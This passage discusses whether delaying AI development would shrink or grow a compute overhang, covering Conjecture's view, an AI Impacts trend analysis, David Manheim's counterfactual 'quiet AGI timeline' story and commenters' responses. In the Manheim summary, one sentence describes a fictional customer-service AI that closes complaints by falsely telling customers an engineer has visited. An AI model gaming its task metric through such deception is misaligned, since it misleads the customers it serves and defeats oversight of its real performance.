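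Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) rejects the wish to avoid overhangs as a reason for advancing AI, and says doing so requires much stronger evidence than people usually offer. In the discussion with Christiano, the company also questioned whether the field would have developed the same way without GPT-2 and GPT-3. It thought these models had made scaling the centre of attention, and that researchers might otherwise have stayed with smaller, specialized systems. On that view, nobody would have been waiting to use the spare computing power, and a delay could have grown instead of shrinking.

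A researcher at AI Impacts looked at whether progress in AI and other technologies slows after a large advance. If each technology follows a trend that depends only on the date, progress should slow until the trend catches up. If advances instead come at random and build on one another, a large one makes all later advances come earlier. In the data, large advances made no difference to the rate of later progress, which fits random advances better and suggests that progress would not speed up to make up for a delay. But the work was preliminary and unpublished, covered few cases and used no rigorous statistics, and the researcher still guessed that Christiano was right.

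### Manheim's quiet timeline

David Manheim's *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* (2025) imagines a late start in detail. In this history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist, and nobody prominent warns about advanced AI. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese laboratories still develop Transformers, but treat them as office software. The first large language models appear in 2021 as an obscure cloud service, slightly better than GPT-2. For several years, companies use these models more and more without making them much bigger.

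In the story, developers discover the value of scale around 2025, when they reach the compute of GPT-3.5, about three years later than OpenAI did. In 2026 they train models as large as GPT-4 for several million dollars each. By 2027 they are spending billions on far better chips, and by 2028 they have roughly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of extremely rapid progress in the real world. Hardly anyone is watching for danger. When a telephone company's system learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited, the industry improves its monitoring screens but otherwise continues as before.

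Manheim thinks someone would eventually have noticed that scaling works, and that progress would then have been faster, with less attention to safety. He calls this a story and says "none of this is evidence." He offers it as a caution against another story, that there would have been more time to make AI safe without the people who worried about AI risk.

The catch-up in the story depends on some convenient assumptions. To supply enough chips for the late boom, Manheim has the Dutch company ASML license its chip-making technology to Intel, Nvidia and others during the pandemic. Prices also have to fall quickly. At Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year, a training run that cost $100 million in 2022 would still cost about $20 million in 2026, and it might well cost more in a world with less demand for AI chips.

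One commenter thought such a world would look much more like the real one than Manheim's story suggests. Thinking machines were already familiar from philosophy classes and science fiction, and plenty of technical people wanted to build better chatbots. The commenter guessed that by 2025 progress would be six months to a year behind, with less concern about catastrophe. Manheim answered that people too easily assume technology is predetermined, and asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. He cited solar power as a technology that developers had neglected for decades. That example supports a long delay better than the rapid catch-up in his story.

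Another commenter suggested that the missing concerns might have returned if companion chatbots had harmed users and politicians had started asking what values such programs should have. The commenter called this unlikely, given how little anyone had actually done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots.

Manheim's scenario also removes far more than the founders of Anthropic. If the founders alone had been missing, DeepMind would still have had researchers who wanted large models for safety work, and OpenAI would still have had Christiano. The delay would probably have been shorter than in Manheim's scenario, so less spare computing power would have built up, and people worried about AI risk would still have been working at both companies when it ended.
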